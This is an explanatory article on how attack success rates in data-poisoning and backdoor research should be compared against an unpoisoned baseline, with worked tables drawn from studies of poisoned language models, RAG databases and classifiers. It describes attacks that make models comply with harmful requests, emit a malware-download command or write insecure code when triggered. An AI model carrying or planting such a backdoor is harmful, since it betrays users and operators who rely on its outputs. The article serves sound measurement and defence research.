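# Comparing attack success rates across tasks with different unpoisoned baseline rates

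## What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which an attacked AI system shows the behaviour that the attacker wanted. Researchers use it mainly to study data poisoning, which means tampering with the data that a system learns from or looks up. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls it the core metric of attack effectiveness, and researchers rely on it to compare attacks, defences, models and tasks. Comparing tasks is difficult because a system may show the attacker's behaviour some of the time without an attack. For example, an unpoisoned program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative will label many of them positive, while an unpoisoned chatbot will almost never answer an English question in German.

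### Poisoning, triggers and target behaviours

A language model learns from a very large body of text, and developers then usually train it further on smaller sets of examples, which is called fine-tuning. In a data poisoning attack, someone inserts altered examples into one of these sets. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, distinguish this from model poisoning, in which the attacker also controls the training procedure and gives the victim a finished model. They trace the practice in deep neural networks to a 2017 attack on image classifiers. The attackers digitally added stickers to pictures of stop signs so that the classifier would misread stop signs with stickers.

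The sticker in that attack is the trigger, a feature of the input that switches on the attacker's behaviour. In text, a trigger can be a rare string such as "cf", a fixed phrase, a particular sentence structure or a topic. The target behaviour is what the attacker wants the model to do, such as output a given label, name a brand, write insecure code or respond in another language. Researchers call the attack a backdoor when the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Some attacks have no trigger, so the target behaviour appears on ordinary inputs.

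Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, show how few poisoned documents an attack can need. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and scattered poisoned documents through the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary prose, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The attack worked at every model size with 250 such documents, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, but failed with 100. They also taught a model to switch from English to German, and another to comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

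An attacker can also poison the documents that a system consults when it answers. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component picks the texts in a database that best match the question, and the language model uses them to write its answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, planted five false texts per question in such databases, one of which held 2,681,468 genuine texts. In their example, the poisoned system names Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. This kind of attack doesn't change the model, so a researcher can get the unpoisoned baseline by running the same model on the original database. After an attack on training data, getting the baseline usually requires training a second model without the poison, which can be expensive.

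### From outputs to a percentage

To compute an attack success rate, a researcher collects test inputs, adds the trigger if the attack has one, runs the poisoned system on them and checks each output against a success criterion, the rule that decides whether the output counts as the target behaviour. Whoever or whatever applies the rule is the judge: a person, a short program or another model. The rate is then

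ASR = test cases whose output meets the success criterion / all test cases counted.

Fendley and colleagues express the same measure in general form, as the average of a success function over the triggered test set. If the attacker wants one particular label, the function returns 1 when the model gives that label and 0 otherwise. If the attacker only wants a mistake, it returns 1 for any wrong label. For free text, it may return a value in between, such as a toxicity score, in which case the "rate" is an average score rather than a share of cases.

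Researchers choose how to define both the numerator and the denominator of an attack success rate. *PoisonedRAG* counts a success when the attacker's answer occurs anywhere in the system's output. On one set of 100 questions, this rule gave 97% for both a system built on PaLM 2 and one built on GPT-4. *PoisonedRAG* also checked the answers by hand, which gave 98% for PaLM 2 and 92% for GPT-4. The criterion can also change between tasks within a paper. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports attack success rates for three kinds of attack and scores each differently. It uses a safety classifier for attacks that unlock harmful answers, looks for explicit refusals where the attacker wants the model to refuse, and checks for the attacker's chosen wrong label in sentiment classification.

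The denominator varies too. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) counts only inputs that the poisoned model classified correctly before the trigger was added, to avoid counting ordinary errors as successful attacks. For classification tasks, Li and colleagues apply the same restriction and also exclude inputs that the model already gave the target label. The choice of denominator can change the rate substantially. Suppose a model correctly classifies 200 reviews without the trigger, half of them positive, and an attacker wants the label "positive". With the trigger, the model labels all 100 positive reviews and 60 of the negative ones as positive. The same outputs give an attack success rate of 80% over all 200 reviews and 60% over the 100 negative ones.

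Such filters remove some of the successes that the attack did not cause, but not necessarily all of them. The trigger's words or style might push even an unpoisoned model towards the target label, and a filter based on the poisoned model's answers to inputs without the trigger cannot detect this effect.

### The clean model and the baseline

Measuring the effect of poisoning requires a comparison with an unpoisoned system. A clean model is trained in the same way as the poisoned one, but without the poisoned data. The unpoisoned baseline rate, p0, is the share of the same test cases in which the target behaviour appears without poisoning. The symbol p1 denotes an attack success rate that is compared with such a baseline.

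Two hypothetical tasks have 100 test cases each. In task A, an assistant answers questions in English, and the attacker wants replies in German. In task B, the assistant labels customer reviews, and the attacker wants the label "positive".

| Task | Target behaviour | Clean model (p0) | Poisoned model (p1) | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | reply in German | 0 of 100 | 60 of 100 | +60 |
| B | label "positive" | 55 of 100 | 70 of 100 | +15 |

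Poisoning accounts for all 60 cases counted as successes on task A but only 15 of the 70 on task B, because the clean model already labels 55 of the task B reviews positive. A results table that lists only attack success rates would show 60% for A and 70% for B, so B would look like the greater success for the attacker.

The figure of 15 is a net change and could include changes in both directions. For example, 25 reviews might have gone from negative to positive and 10 the other way. But poisoning cannot have produced more than 45 new "positive" labels on task B, because the clean model labeled only 45 reviews negative. That is still fewer than the 60 new German replies on task A. This limit also complicates the comparison, since the net gain of 15 on B is a third of the 45 reviews that could have become positive. Whether to report a difference, a ratio or such a share is a separate decision.

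Real experiments also have starting rates above zero. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) studies control programs that learn by imitating recorded actions. The attack taught such a program to choose the "gas" action whenever a small red patch appeared in the image. After the attacker marked 5% of the "gas" examples, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, the program chose "gas" in about 100% of triggered cases, up from chance level. Because it already chose "gas" some of the time before the attack, the poison does not account for the full 100%.

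### What "70% against 60%" supports

In the invented example, the raw rates support only the claim that the target behaviour is more common on task B. A reader might also conclude that the attack is more effective on B or that the model is more vulnerable on B, but those are different claims.

That claim is only about output counts, but it can be useful. Someone who has to work with the poisoned system may care mainly that 70 reviews in 100 come out positive, whatever the cause. The claim holds for the cases tested. Extending it to all reviews and questions would take a larger sample, because with 100 independent cases per task, an approximate 95% interval for the ten-point gap runs from about 3 points in A's favour to 23 in B's.

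Calling the attack more effective on B implies that the poison caused a larger change there. The raw rates cannot establish this without p0, and here the baseline rates suggest that the change was smaller on B.

Vulnerability is a still broader notion, concerning how easily an attacker could bring about the behaviour. This depends on the dose (the amount of poison) and the kind of attack as well as the outcome. When Souly and colleagues varied the mix of clean and poisoned data in their language-switching experiments, the number of poisoned examples the model had seen largely determined the attack success rate. So if the attacker on task A had used ten times as many poisoned examples as the attacker on task B, the rise of 60 points on A would not show that the model is more vulnerable there. Comparing vulnerability requires knowing the dose and kind of attack as well as p0.

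Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make a similar distinction for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. If one jailbreak succeeds in 65% of attempts and another in 40%, the first succeeded more often in that test, but they argue that calling it the better method needs separate support.

### Why clean accuracy is not a baseline

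The usual definitions of the attack success rate do not include the unpoisoned baseline rate, p0. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) defines the attack success rate as the fraction of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target label. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) divides the number of successful triggered outputs by the number of triggered inputs. In the general formula of Fendley and colleagues, the poisoned model is the only model taken as an argument.

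The omission persists even when researchers have a clean model. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran a clean and a poisoned model on inputs with and without the trigger to locate the backdoor inside the network. In the attacks for which they give details, the trigger alone moved the clean model's preference for the target label by 0.3 to 0.7 on their internal scale, while the trigger and poisoning together produced a shift of 15 to 27. This suggests that the trigger alone did little in those experiments, but their attack success rate still counts only the poisoned model's outputs.

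Along with the attack success rate, many papers report clean accuracy, which is the share of inputs without the trigger that the poisoned model gets right. Despite its name, it does not measure the accuracy of an unpoisoned model. It shows whether the attack damaged the model's performance on ordinary inputs, which matters to an attacker who wants to avoid detection.

| Quantity | Model | Inputs | What counts |
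|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (p1) | poisoned | test cases, with the trigger if there is one | target behaviour |
| Unpoisoned baseline rate (p0) | clean | the same test cases | target behaviour |
| False trigger rate | poisoned | without the trigger | target behaviour |
| Clean accuracy | poisoned | without the trigger | correct answers |

Clean accuracy does not determine p0. Suppose the clean and poisoned models both label every untriggered review correctly, and the trigger has no effect on the clean model. If 55 of the 100 test reviews are positive, p0 for the label "positive" is 55%. If only 10 are positive, p0 is 10%, although clean accuracy is 100% in both cases.

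*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) has a typical results table, with columns for accuracy, loss of accuracy, a second accuracy measure and the attack success rate, which ranges from 96.67% to 100%. The table does not report how often a clean model gives the target label. The omission probably matters little for these tasks, which sort images of digits and clothing into ten classes, because a competent clean model should seldom pick the target class for an image of something else. The same columns would be far less informative for a task with two labels.

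The term "clean accuracy" adds to the confusion. In the language-switching experiments of Souly and colleagues, it is the share of outputs generated without the trigger in which the model does not switch language. It is therefore the complement of the false trigger rate and does not measure correctness. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark for attacks and defences, reports attack success rates with and without the trigger, both measured on the poisoned model. The rate without the trigger is closer to a baseline than accuracy is, because it counts the target behaviour, but the poison may already have altered it.

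*PoisonedRAG* reports that, without any attack, the system answered 70%, 80% and 83% of the target questions correctly on its three datasets. Any number of the wrong answers could have been the one the attacker chose, so p0 on the first dataset could be anywhere from zero to roughly 30%. But when Zou and colleagues planted texts that merely repeated the question, the attacker's answer appeared in only 3%, 6% and 2% of cases. The true baseline is therefore probably a few per cent at most, and it contributes little to the reported success rates of 97%, 99% and 91%.

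Some researchers measure the unpoisoned baseline rate. *BadAgent* (2024), which studies models that carry out tasks with software tools, computes the attack success rate for benign models as well as attacked ones. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) runs a clean model and a poisoned model on the same triggered test set and takes the difference between their rates.

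## Which unpoisoned rate serves as the baseline

To get a baseline, a researcher has to choose a model and a set of inputs, and published work differs on both. Some researchers run a clean model on inputs that contain the trigger. Others run the poisoned model on inputs without the trigger, or use the model as it was before any fine-tuning. These choices can give baselines tens of percentage points apart for the same attack.

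If the attack has a trigger, two models and two kinds of input give four rates:

| | Trigger absent | Trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | how often the target behaviour occurs on ordinary inputs anyway | unpoisoned baseline rate (p0), which includes any effect of the trigger's own wording or style |
| Poisoned model | false trigger rate, which includes any effect of the poison on ordinary inputs | attack success rate (p1) |

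Subtracting p0 from p1 shows how much poisoning changed the rate on triggered inputs. Subtracting the false trigger rate from p1 shows how much the trigger changes the rate in an already poisoned model. The clean model's two rates differ only if the trigger affects a model that never learned to respond to it. A stray word usually has little effect on a clean model, but rewriting a whole text in another style can have a large one. If an attack has no trigger, only the left-hand column applies, and p0 is the clean model's rate on ordinary inputs.

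### The clean model on triggered texts

*Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, by Lingfeng Shen and three colleagues at Tencent, introduced the attack success rate difference (ASRD). They took the absolute difference between the rates of a poisoned and a clean text classifier on the same triggered texts:

ASRD = |p1 - p0|.

The experiments covered three kinds of trigger. A style attack rewrites the text in the style of poetry, song lyrics, Shakespeare or the Bible, a syntactic attack rewrites it with a particular sentence structure, and an inserted-word attack adds a fixed word. The test data included film reviews (SST-2), posts from a hate speech dataset and news items sorted by topic (AG News). The classifiers included BERT, a pretrained language model, and the LSTM, an older type of neural network.

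| Attack | Dataset | Classifier | Clean model (p0) | Poisoned model (p1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style (poetry) | hate speech | BERT | 88.55% | 90.04% | 1.49 |
| Style (poetry) | SST-2 | BERT | 79.45% | 93.35% | 13.90 |
| Syntactic | SST-2 | LSTM | 47.59% | 93.08% | 45.49 |
| Syntactic | AG News | LSTM | 4.82% | 98.49% | 93.67 |
| Inserted word | SST-2 | BERT | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 |

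The attack success rates in the table all lie between 90% and 100%, but their differences from baseline range from 1.49 to 93.67 points. For the syntactic attack on the LSTM, the success rates on SST-2 and AG News are about 5 points apart, while the differences from baseline are 48 points apart. The style attack had little effect on the hate speech data. Across four styles and three classifiers, poisoning added 0.18 to 4.57 points to clean rates of 88% to 91%. Shen and colleagues left that dataset out of their later tests of defences because they did not think such a small difference amounted to a backdoor.

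Under one definition, an attack's strength is significantly overestimated if the clean model's attack success rate is more than a quarter of the poisoned model's. That threshold is harsh in some cases. The syntactic attack on BERT raised the rate on SST-2 from 25.46% to 98.18%, which just meets the definition even though poisoning added almost 73 points.

The paper offers two explanations for the high clean rates. Rewriting can produce odd sentences unlike any in the training data, which the clean model misclassifies. A test based on each sentence's probability under a language model flagged 21.1% of the poetry-style SST-2 texts as out of distribution. Rewriting can also change what a text says. Style transfer may turn a negative review into praise, so a model that labels it positive is correct, but the attack success rate still counts that label as a success for the attacker. Shen and colleagues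 used an automatic method to find texts with suspect labels, then read them, and they print four examples in which the attacker's label is correct.

These explanations probably account for only part of the baseline. Even if the clean model gave the attacker's label to every out-of-distribution text, those texts would explain only 21 of the 79 points on SST-2, and the paper does not count the texts whose meaning changed. It also does not repeat the analysis on AG News, where clean models put more than 80% of restyled news items into the attacker's chosen topic, far above the 25% expected from guessing evenly among four topics. But subtracting p0 does not require knowing the cause, because the clean model was tested on the same rewritten texts.

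The cause does matter for what an attacker could do without poisoning. If a clean model misclassifies poetry, an attacker can exploit that weakness by rewriting inputs as poems, and Shen and colleagues suggest comparing this method with other attacks that only alter inputs. If the rewriting has made the review positive, the clean model's label is correct and the attacker has gained nothing.

### When poisoning lowers the rate

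The absolute value in ASRD makes every difference positive. This does not affect the paper's results, since every poisoned model there has a higher rate than its clean counterpart, but it would misrepresent an experiment in which poisoning lowered the rate.

Li and colleagues report such an experiment. The attacker trains an add-on component on poisoned data, and a user merges it into a language model, which should then comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger. A small Llama model complied with 97 of 99 harmful test requests before the merge and 94 afterwards. Its attack success rate is 94.95%, but the signed difference is -3.03 points. ASRD would be +3.03, the same as for an attack that made the model comply with three more requests. A Qwen model went from complying with 1 of the 99 requests to complying with 90, a rise of 89.90 points. Its attack success rate is 90.91%, lower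 than the Llama model's. Li and colleagues attribute the Llama result mainly to the model's lack of refusals before the attack.

A drop of three cases in 99 could easily be chance. Over repeated experiments, chance differences average out if they are signed, because some are positive and some negative. Absolute differences are never negative, so an attack that does nothing will still appear to have an effect. Suppose a clean and a poisoned model both show the target behaviour with probability 50%, and a researcher tests each on 100 cases with independent outcomes. The absolute difference will average about 5.6 points. If both probabilities are 1%, it will average about 1 point. When attacks are weak, ASRD therefore tends to be higher on tasks with baselines near 50%. The signed difference, p1 - p0, avoids this bias and also shows when poisoning made the target behaviour less common.

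### The false trigger rate

The false trigger rate comes from research on whether a backdoor stays hidden. People might set off a backdoor by accident, so Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) proposed the measure, as the "false triggered rate", in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*. They poisoned a BERT classifier of film reviews so that it gave the attacker's label when a review contained a long sentence about seeing the film with friends at a nearby cinema the previous weekend. They then inserted that sentence, or a shorter version of it, into reviews whose true label was not the attacker's.

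| Text inserted | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| full trigger sentence | 6.21% | 95.97% |
| only the part about friends | 6.90% | 94.41% |
| only the part about last weekend | 6.70% | 92.65% |
| only the part about a nearby cinema | 5.77% | 39.59% |

The full trigger sentence had a success rate almost 90 points above the clean model's rate on the same reviews, but less than 2 points above the poisoned model's rate on reviews with only the part about friends. So the poison had changed the model a great deal, and the model had learned to react to much more than the exact trigger.

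Yang and colleagues define the false trigger rate of a sentence as the average over its shorter versions, which is about 76% for the three in the table. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in coding assistants, defines it more broadly as the probability that the poisoned model produces the attacker's output on a clean input without the trigger. The two definitions can give very different values for the same model. Yang and colleagues' poisoned classifier got 93.41% of ordinary reviews right, almost the same as the clean classifier's 93.46%, so it cannot have wrongly given the attacker's label to many of them. A false trigger rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the inputs were, and in particular whether they contained parts of the trigger.

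In some experiments the poisoned behaviour spreads to inputs without the trigger. Li and colleagues repeated the *BadAgent* attack on small models that carry out operating-system tasks, using a command that downloads malware as the target behaviour. When half of the training examples were poisoned, a three-billion-parameter Llama model produced the command in 100% of cases, both with and without the trigger. They do not give a rate for a clean model, but one would hardly ever write this command unprompted. The poisoned model's rate with the trigger is therefore close to 100 points above a clean model's, but no higher than its own rate without the trigger. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the same mixture produced the command in 100% of triggered cases but only 5% of untriggered ones.

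ASRD (p1 - p0) includes every effect of the poison on the test inputs, although Shen and colleagues describe it as measuring the contribution of the backdoor trigger. Given this result, none of the rise for the larger Llama model would depend on the trigger.

The two baselines can also differ in the opposite direction. In an invented example, attack X rewrites reviews in an unusual style and attack Y inserts a common phrase. Both have an attack success rate of 90%.

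| | Clean, no trigger | Clean, trigger (p0) | Poisoned, no trigger (false trigger rate) | Poisoned, trigger (p1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack X | 5% | 80% | 5% | 90% |
| Attack Y | 5% | 5% | 80% | 90% |

X adds 10 points and Y adds 85 when the baseline is the clean model's rate on triggered inputs, but these figures swap when the baseline is the false trigger rate. The rewriting in X would mostly have produced the attacker's label without any poisoning. Poisoning caused nearly all of Y's successes, but it also made the model give the attacker's label on almost all inputs, including those without the trigger.

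All four rates together show how much of the effect needs both the poison and the trigger. For X, the trigger raises the poisoned model's rate by 85 points and the clean model's by 75, which leaves 10 points. For Y, it raises the poisoned model's rate by 10 points and the clean model's by none, which also leaves 10. In symbols, this is

(p1 - false trigger rate) - (p0 - clean rate without the trigger).

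The appropriate baseline for comparing poisoning's effect on the attacker's inputs across tasks is p0, because the poisoned and clean models receive the same inputs and differ only in their training data. The false trigger rate better shows whether the attacker controls when the behaviour appears and whether ordinary users are likely to encounter it. An operator worried about malware downloads would care about a false trigger rate of 100% whatever the clean model does.

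*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* counts only the inputs that the poisoned model got right without the trigger. Doing so would not correct the score of attack X. The model classifies the original reviews correctly but does poorly on the rewritten ones, so X would still have a high success rate.

### The model before fine-tuning

To avoid training a clean model, researchers sometimes compare the poisoned model with the one they started from. The starting model was trained on neither the poison nor the ordinary fine-tuning examples, so any difference between the two models combines the effect of the poison with the effect of fine-tuning itself.

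Li and colleagues report figures that separate these effects for an attack without a trigger. They tested models on 100 harmful requests before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, and after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples that included 250 harmful question-answer pairs. The rates below are the shares of requests that the models did not refuse.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After harmless fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
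|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 18% | 5% | 96% |
| Qwen, 4 billion parameters | 0% | 1% | 94% |

Harmless fine-tuning lowered the Llama model's compliance by 13 points. Poisoning therefore raised compliance by 78 points measured from the starting model, but by 91 points measured from the model fine-tuned on harmless examples. For Qwen, the corresponding rises are 94 and 93 points. The choice of baseline affects the comparison between the models. Poisoning appears to have raised compliance by 16 points more in Qwen than in Llama when the starting models are the baselines, but by only 2 points more when the fine-tuned models are.

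Fine-tuning on harmless text can also make a model less safe. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, two rounds of intensive training on ten harmless questions, with different answers in each round, cut the Llama model's refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 6%. This was a deliberate attack that worked by overfitting, or learning a few examples too closely. But it shows that a clean model has to match the poisoned one in its training schedule as well as its ordinary data. A model trained once on the same examples would be a poor baseline for one trained on them twenty times.

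*BackdoorLLM* reports all four combinations of model and trigger, with the original language model in place of a clean fine-tuned one. These are its results for a simple inserted-word attack on the model Mistral-7B-Instruct:

| Target behaviour | Original, no trigger | Original, trigger | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| comply with harmful requests | 84.47% | 83.21% | 57.92% | 89.80% |
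| refuse ordinary requests | 0.10% | 0.25% | 0.10% | 92.10% |

For refusals, the choice of baseline hardly matters because the attack success rate is about 92 points above either one. For harmful requests, the attack success rate is 6.59 points above the original model's rate on triggered inputs but 31.88 points above the false trigger rate. The attack success rates on the two tasks differ by only 2.3 points, but the attack has a far larger effect on refusals under either baseline.

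The poisoned model complied with untriggered harmful requests much less often than the original did, probably because the fine-tuning data also contained normal responses, which may have taught it to refuse when the trigger was absent. A clean model trained on those normal responses alone might therefore have had a rate well below 83%. In that case the poison would account for more than 6.59 points, though how much more is unknown without that model. The false trigger rate might be close to that model's rate, but only if the poison had little effect on untriggered requests and the trigger had little effect on a clean model.

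*BackdoorLLM* uses the word "baseline" for false trigger rates. It cites rates of 61.70% and 61.22% for Mistral under two other attacks as evidence of inherent vulnerabilities in the model. But both figures come from poisoned models, so the original model's 84.47% is better evidence for that claim. The benchmark also gives only one triggered rate per task for each original model, although its five attacks use different triggers. These triggers could affect the original model differently, so each attack strictly needs its own p0.

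### Two baselines in FLOATDOOR

*FLOATDOOR* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which the trigger is the hardware that runs the model. The input text is the same in every condition, so "trigger absent" means running the model on a different type of processor. The first of two training stages made small numerical differences between processors easier for the model to detect, and the second taught it to behave differently depending on the processor.

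One target behaviour was writing insecure code. The test used difficult Python tasks on which unmodified models also make security mistakes, and an automated code checker flagged vulnerable answers.

| Model and hardware | Share of vulnerable answers |
|---|---|
| after the first stage only | 11.8% |
| after both stages, other processor | 15.7% |
| after both stages, target processor | 49.0% |

Loose and colleagues report a rise of 37.3 points over the 11.8% baseline on the target processor and 3.9 points on the other. They also say the model is about three times as likely to write vulnerable code on the target processor, but here they compare 49.0% with the false trigger rate of 15.7%. Against the 11.8% baseline, the ratio would be about four.

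The 11.8% comes from a model that had been through the first stage of the attack but not the second, so that model is neither the original nor a clean one. The second stage also taught the model to write secure code for the other processor. A clean model would go through that stage with secure code for both processors. If this training reduced ordinary security mistakes, p0 would be lower than 11.8% and the rise larger than 37.3 points.

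The other target behaviour was to begin each answer with an invisible character that identified the processor. Across five combinations of processors, the models produced the right character in 92% to 99% of answers. Loose and colleagues give no unpoisoned baseline for this task, but it is probably close to zero, since nothing would lead an ordinary model to start an answer with that character. The raw success rates of the two tasks differ by 43 to 50 points. If the missing baseline is near zero, the rises over baseline differ by about 55 to 62 points. Part of that gap may come from the models, because the code experiment used one with twice as many parameters.

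A baseline near zero does not show that the model recognised its hardware. A poisoned model that always produced the same character would be right half the time with two processors and a third of the time with three. The reported 92% to 99% is well above both, which supports the claim that the models distinguished between processors. A clean model could not have provided this check, because it produces none of these characters.

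## How the range of possible outputs sets the baseline

The unpoisoned baseline rate, p0, depends heavily on how many different outputs a task allows. If a sentiment classifier has only two labels, it labels every negative review it misclassifies as "positive", and each of these errors counts as a success for an attacker who wants that label, even without poisoning. An assistant that writes free text can make many different errors, almost none of which produce the exact sentence an attacker has chosen. For classifiers, researchers can estimate p0 from the number of labels and the clean model's error rate.

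### From the number of labels to p0

Researchers often leave out test cases whose true label is already the target. Let e be the clean model's error rate on the remaining cases, with the trigger added. On these cases the clean model can only give the target label by making an error, so

p0 = e × s,

where s is the share of its errors that land on the target.

With two labels, the target is the only wrong answer, so s is 1 and p0 equals e. A classifier that gets 8% of negative reviews wrong has a baseline of 8% for "positive". With K labels, each case has K - 1 wrong answers, and if errors spread evenly over them, p0 is e/(K - 1). A traffic sign classifier with 43 labels and a 3% error rate then has a baseline of 3%/42, or about 0.07%.

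Leaving the target class in the test set would change both figures. If all classes are equally common and have the same error rate, the sentiment classifier would give the target label in 50% of cases and the traffic sign classifier in about 2.3%, and almost all of these answers would be correct.

### Uneven errors and popular labels

Classifiers rarely spread their errors evenly. One that reads traffic signs is more likely to confuse two speed limits than to mistake a speed limit for a stop sign. If a third of its errors are the speed limit that the attacker wants, p0 is 1%, rather than the 0.07% that evenly spread errors would give. However the errors are spread, p0 can't exceed e, which is 3% here.

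Some labels receive misclassified inputs of all kinds. Suppose a program sorts customers' messages into ten departments and gets 12% of them wrong. If the errors were spread evenly, each label would have a baseline of 1.3%. But if three quarters of the misdirected messages go to "general enquiries", that label has a baseline of 9%, while a label that receives one error in a hundred has a baseline of 0.12%, so the choice of target alone would change p0 by a factor of 75.

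With two labels, the error rate can still differ between the classes. A classifier that gets 8% of a balanced set of reviews wrong might misclassify 14% of the negative ones and 2% of the positive ones. The baseline is then 14% when the target label is "positive" and 2% when it is "negative".

Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022), in *BITE*, report enough data to try the calculation on real tasks. They poisoned 1% of the training data of BERT classifiers and measured attack success only on test cases that did not already have the target label. One of their attacks rewrote texts in the style of the Bible. The estimates of p0 below assume that errors are spread evenly across classes and use a clean model's overall error rate on ordinary texts.

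| Task | Labels | Target | Clean error rate | Estimated p0 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film reviews (SST-2) | 2 | positive | 8.7% | 8.7% | 17.0% |
| hate speech | 2 | clean | 8.6% | 8.6% | 55.3% |
| emotions in tweets | 4 | anger | 19.9% | 6.6% | 20.8% |
| types of question | 6 | abbreviation | 3.1% | 0.6% | 15.6% |

The attack success rate is slightly higher on film reviews than on questions, but it is only 8 points above the estimated baseline on film reviews, compared with 15 points on questions.

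The two tasks with two labels have nearly the same estimate, but their success rates are 38 points apart. A common target label could explain much of that gap. If only 15% of the posts were hateful and all the unpoisoned model's errors fell on those, it would label 57% of the hateful posts "clean" (free of hate speech), even though its overall accuracy is above 91%. Gupta and colleagues report neither the label shares nor an unpoisoned model's rate on the rewritten posts, so this explanation is a guess, but the high rates that Shen and colleagues found for unpoisoned models on restyled hate speech data make it plausible.

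The number of labels also matters when rewriting makes the attacker's label correct, as in the examples that Shen and colleagues print. Gupta and colleagues had people label a small sample of rewritten film reviews. About 20% of the Bible-style versions and 38% of those rewritten with a particular sentence structure no longer had their original label. One complaint that John Leguizamo is no dramatic actor in this film became a remark that he can be a comedian. If the annotators chose between the same two labels, every negative review that lost its label became positive. Both percentages are higher than the corresponding attack success rates, 17.0% for the Bible style and 30.9% for the sentence structure, so correct answers to altered reviews could account for all the successes on this task. With six labels, an altered question could belong to any of five other types, only one of which is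 the target.

### An attack that only breaks the model

Poisoning can also raise the success rate by damaging the model. Suppose the trigger makes a model ignore its input and pick uniformly at random from the possible answers. Some answers will match the target even though the attacker has no influence over which one the model picks. The last column below shows a second case, in which the trigger produces the target behaviour 20% of the time and random answers otherwise.

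| Possible outputs | Random answers only | Target in 20% of cases, random otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| two labels | 50% | 60% |
| ten labels | 10% | 28% |
| 43 labels | 2.3% | 22% |
| free text, target is a fixed sentence | almost 0% | 20% |

A model is very unlikely to produce a specific sentence by chance, even with a small vocabulary. If it drew ten words at random from a vocabulary of 1,000, it would produce a given ten-word sentence on average once in 10^30 attempts.

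Equal rates can therefore reflect very different degrees of control. An attack success rate of 60% for a fixed sentence means that the attack itself produces the sentence in three cases out of five. On a task with two labels, the same rate could come from an attack that works in one case out of five and otherwise only confuses the model into guessing at random.

Subtracting p0 does not solve this problem. If the clean model has an 8% error rate on two labels, random answers raise the rate to 50%. The poison caused the 42-point increase, but the attacker still doesn't control the label. To check whether the model has learned to answer "positive" or is answering at random, a researcher can add the trigger to reviews that are already positive, which the attack success rate leaves out. A model that has learned to answer "positive" will still label them positive, while one that answers at random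 will label half of them negative. With more than two labels, it also helps to count how often each wrong label appears, since random answers would be spread about equally among them.

If any wrong label counts as a successful attack, having more labels makes accidental success more likely. Random guesses are wrong 50% of the time with two labels, 90% with ten and 97.7% with 43.

### Ten classes against 43

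A larger output space lowers the chance of hitting the target by accident, but it may also make the target behaviour harder or easier to cause deliberately. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) attacked image classifiers with 10 and 43 classes. They edited the weights of trained classifiers, without poisoning any training data, and computed a faint pattern of pixel changes as the trigger. They also ran the triggered images through the clean classifiers, which gives a true p0 to compare with the even-error estimate. The datasets are CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs), and the figures are averages over ten runs.

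| Dataset | Classes | Network | Even-error estimate | Measured p0 | Attack success rate (p1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ConvNet | 2.2% | 0.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ResNet-18 | 1.5% | 1.8% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ViT | 0.3% | 18.6% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | 10 | ConvNet | 1.0% | 28.6% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | 10 | ResNet-18 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | 10 | ViT | 0.3% | 0.4% | 95.5% |
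| GTSRB | 43 | ConvNet | 0.3% | 11.6% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | 43 | ResNet-18 | 0.1% | 2.8% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | 43 | ViT | 0.05% | 1.2% | 70.8% |

Attack success was lowest on the traffic signs. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of classes competing with the target in the network's final layer, and they expect any attack that works through that layer to face the same difficulty. But the number of classes can't fully explain the result, because CIFAR-10 and SVHN both have ten classes and their average success rates still differ by 14 points (97.5% and 83.8%). That difference is almost as large as the 15-point gap between SVHN and the traffic signs. The traffic sign results also varied greatly between runs, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points.

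The label-count estimate can be far from the measured baseline. It is close for the ResNet-18 and the ViT on SVHN, but for the ConvNet on the same dataset it gives 1.0% when the measured rate is 28.6%. The estimate uses the error rate on ordinary images, but this trigger can affect even a clean classifier because Choudhary and colleagues optimised it against the part of the network that the attack leaves unchanged. For the ViT on CIFAR-10, p0 averaged 18.6% with a standard deviation of 35.5 points, which suggests that in a few runs the trigger pushed the clean classifier strongly towards the target.

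These baselines change the comparison between tasks. The ConvNet's attack success rate is almost the same on SVHN and the traffic signs, but the rise over the clean model is 47 points on SVHN and 63 on the traffic signs. That 16-point gap could be due to chance, because the results vary so much between runs.

### Longer texts and freer tasks

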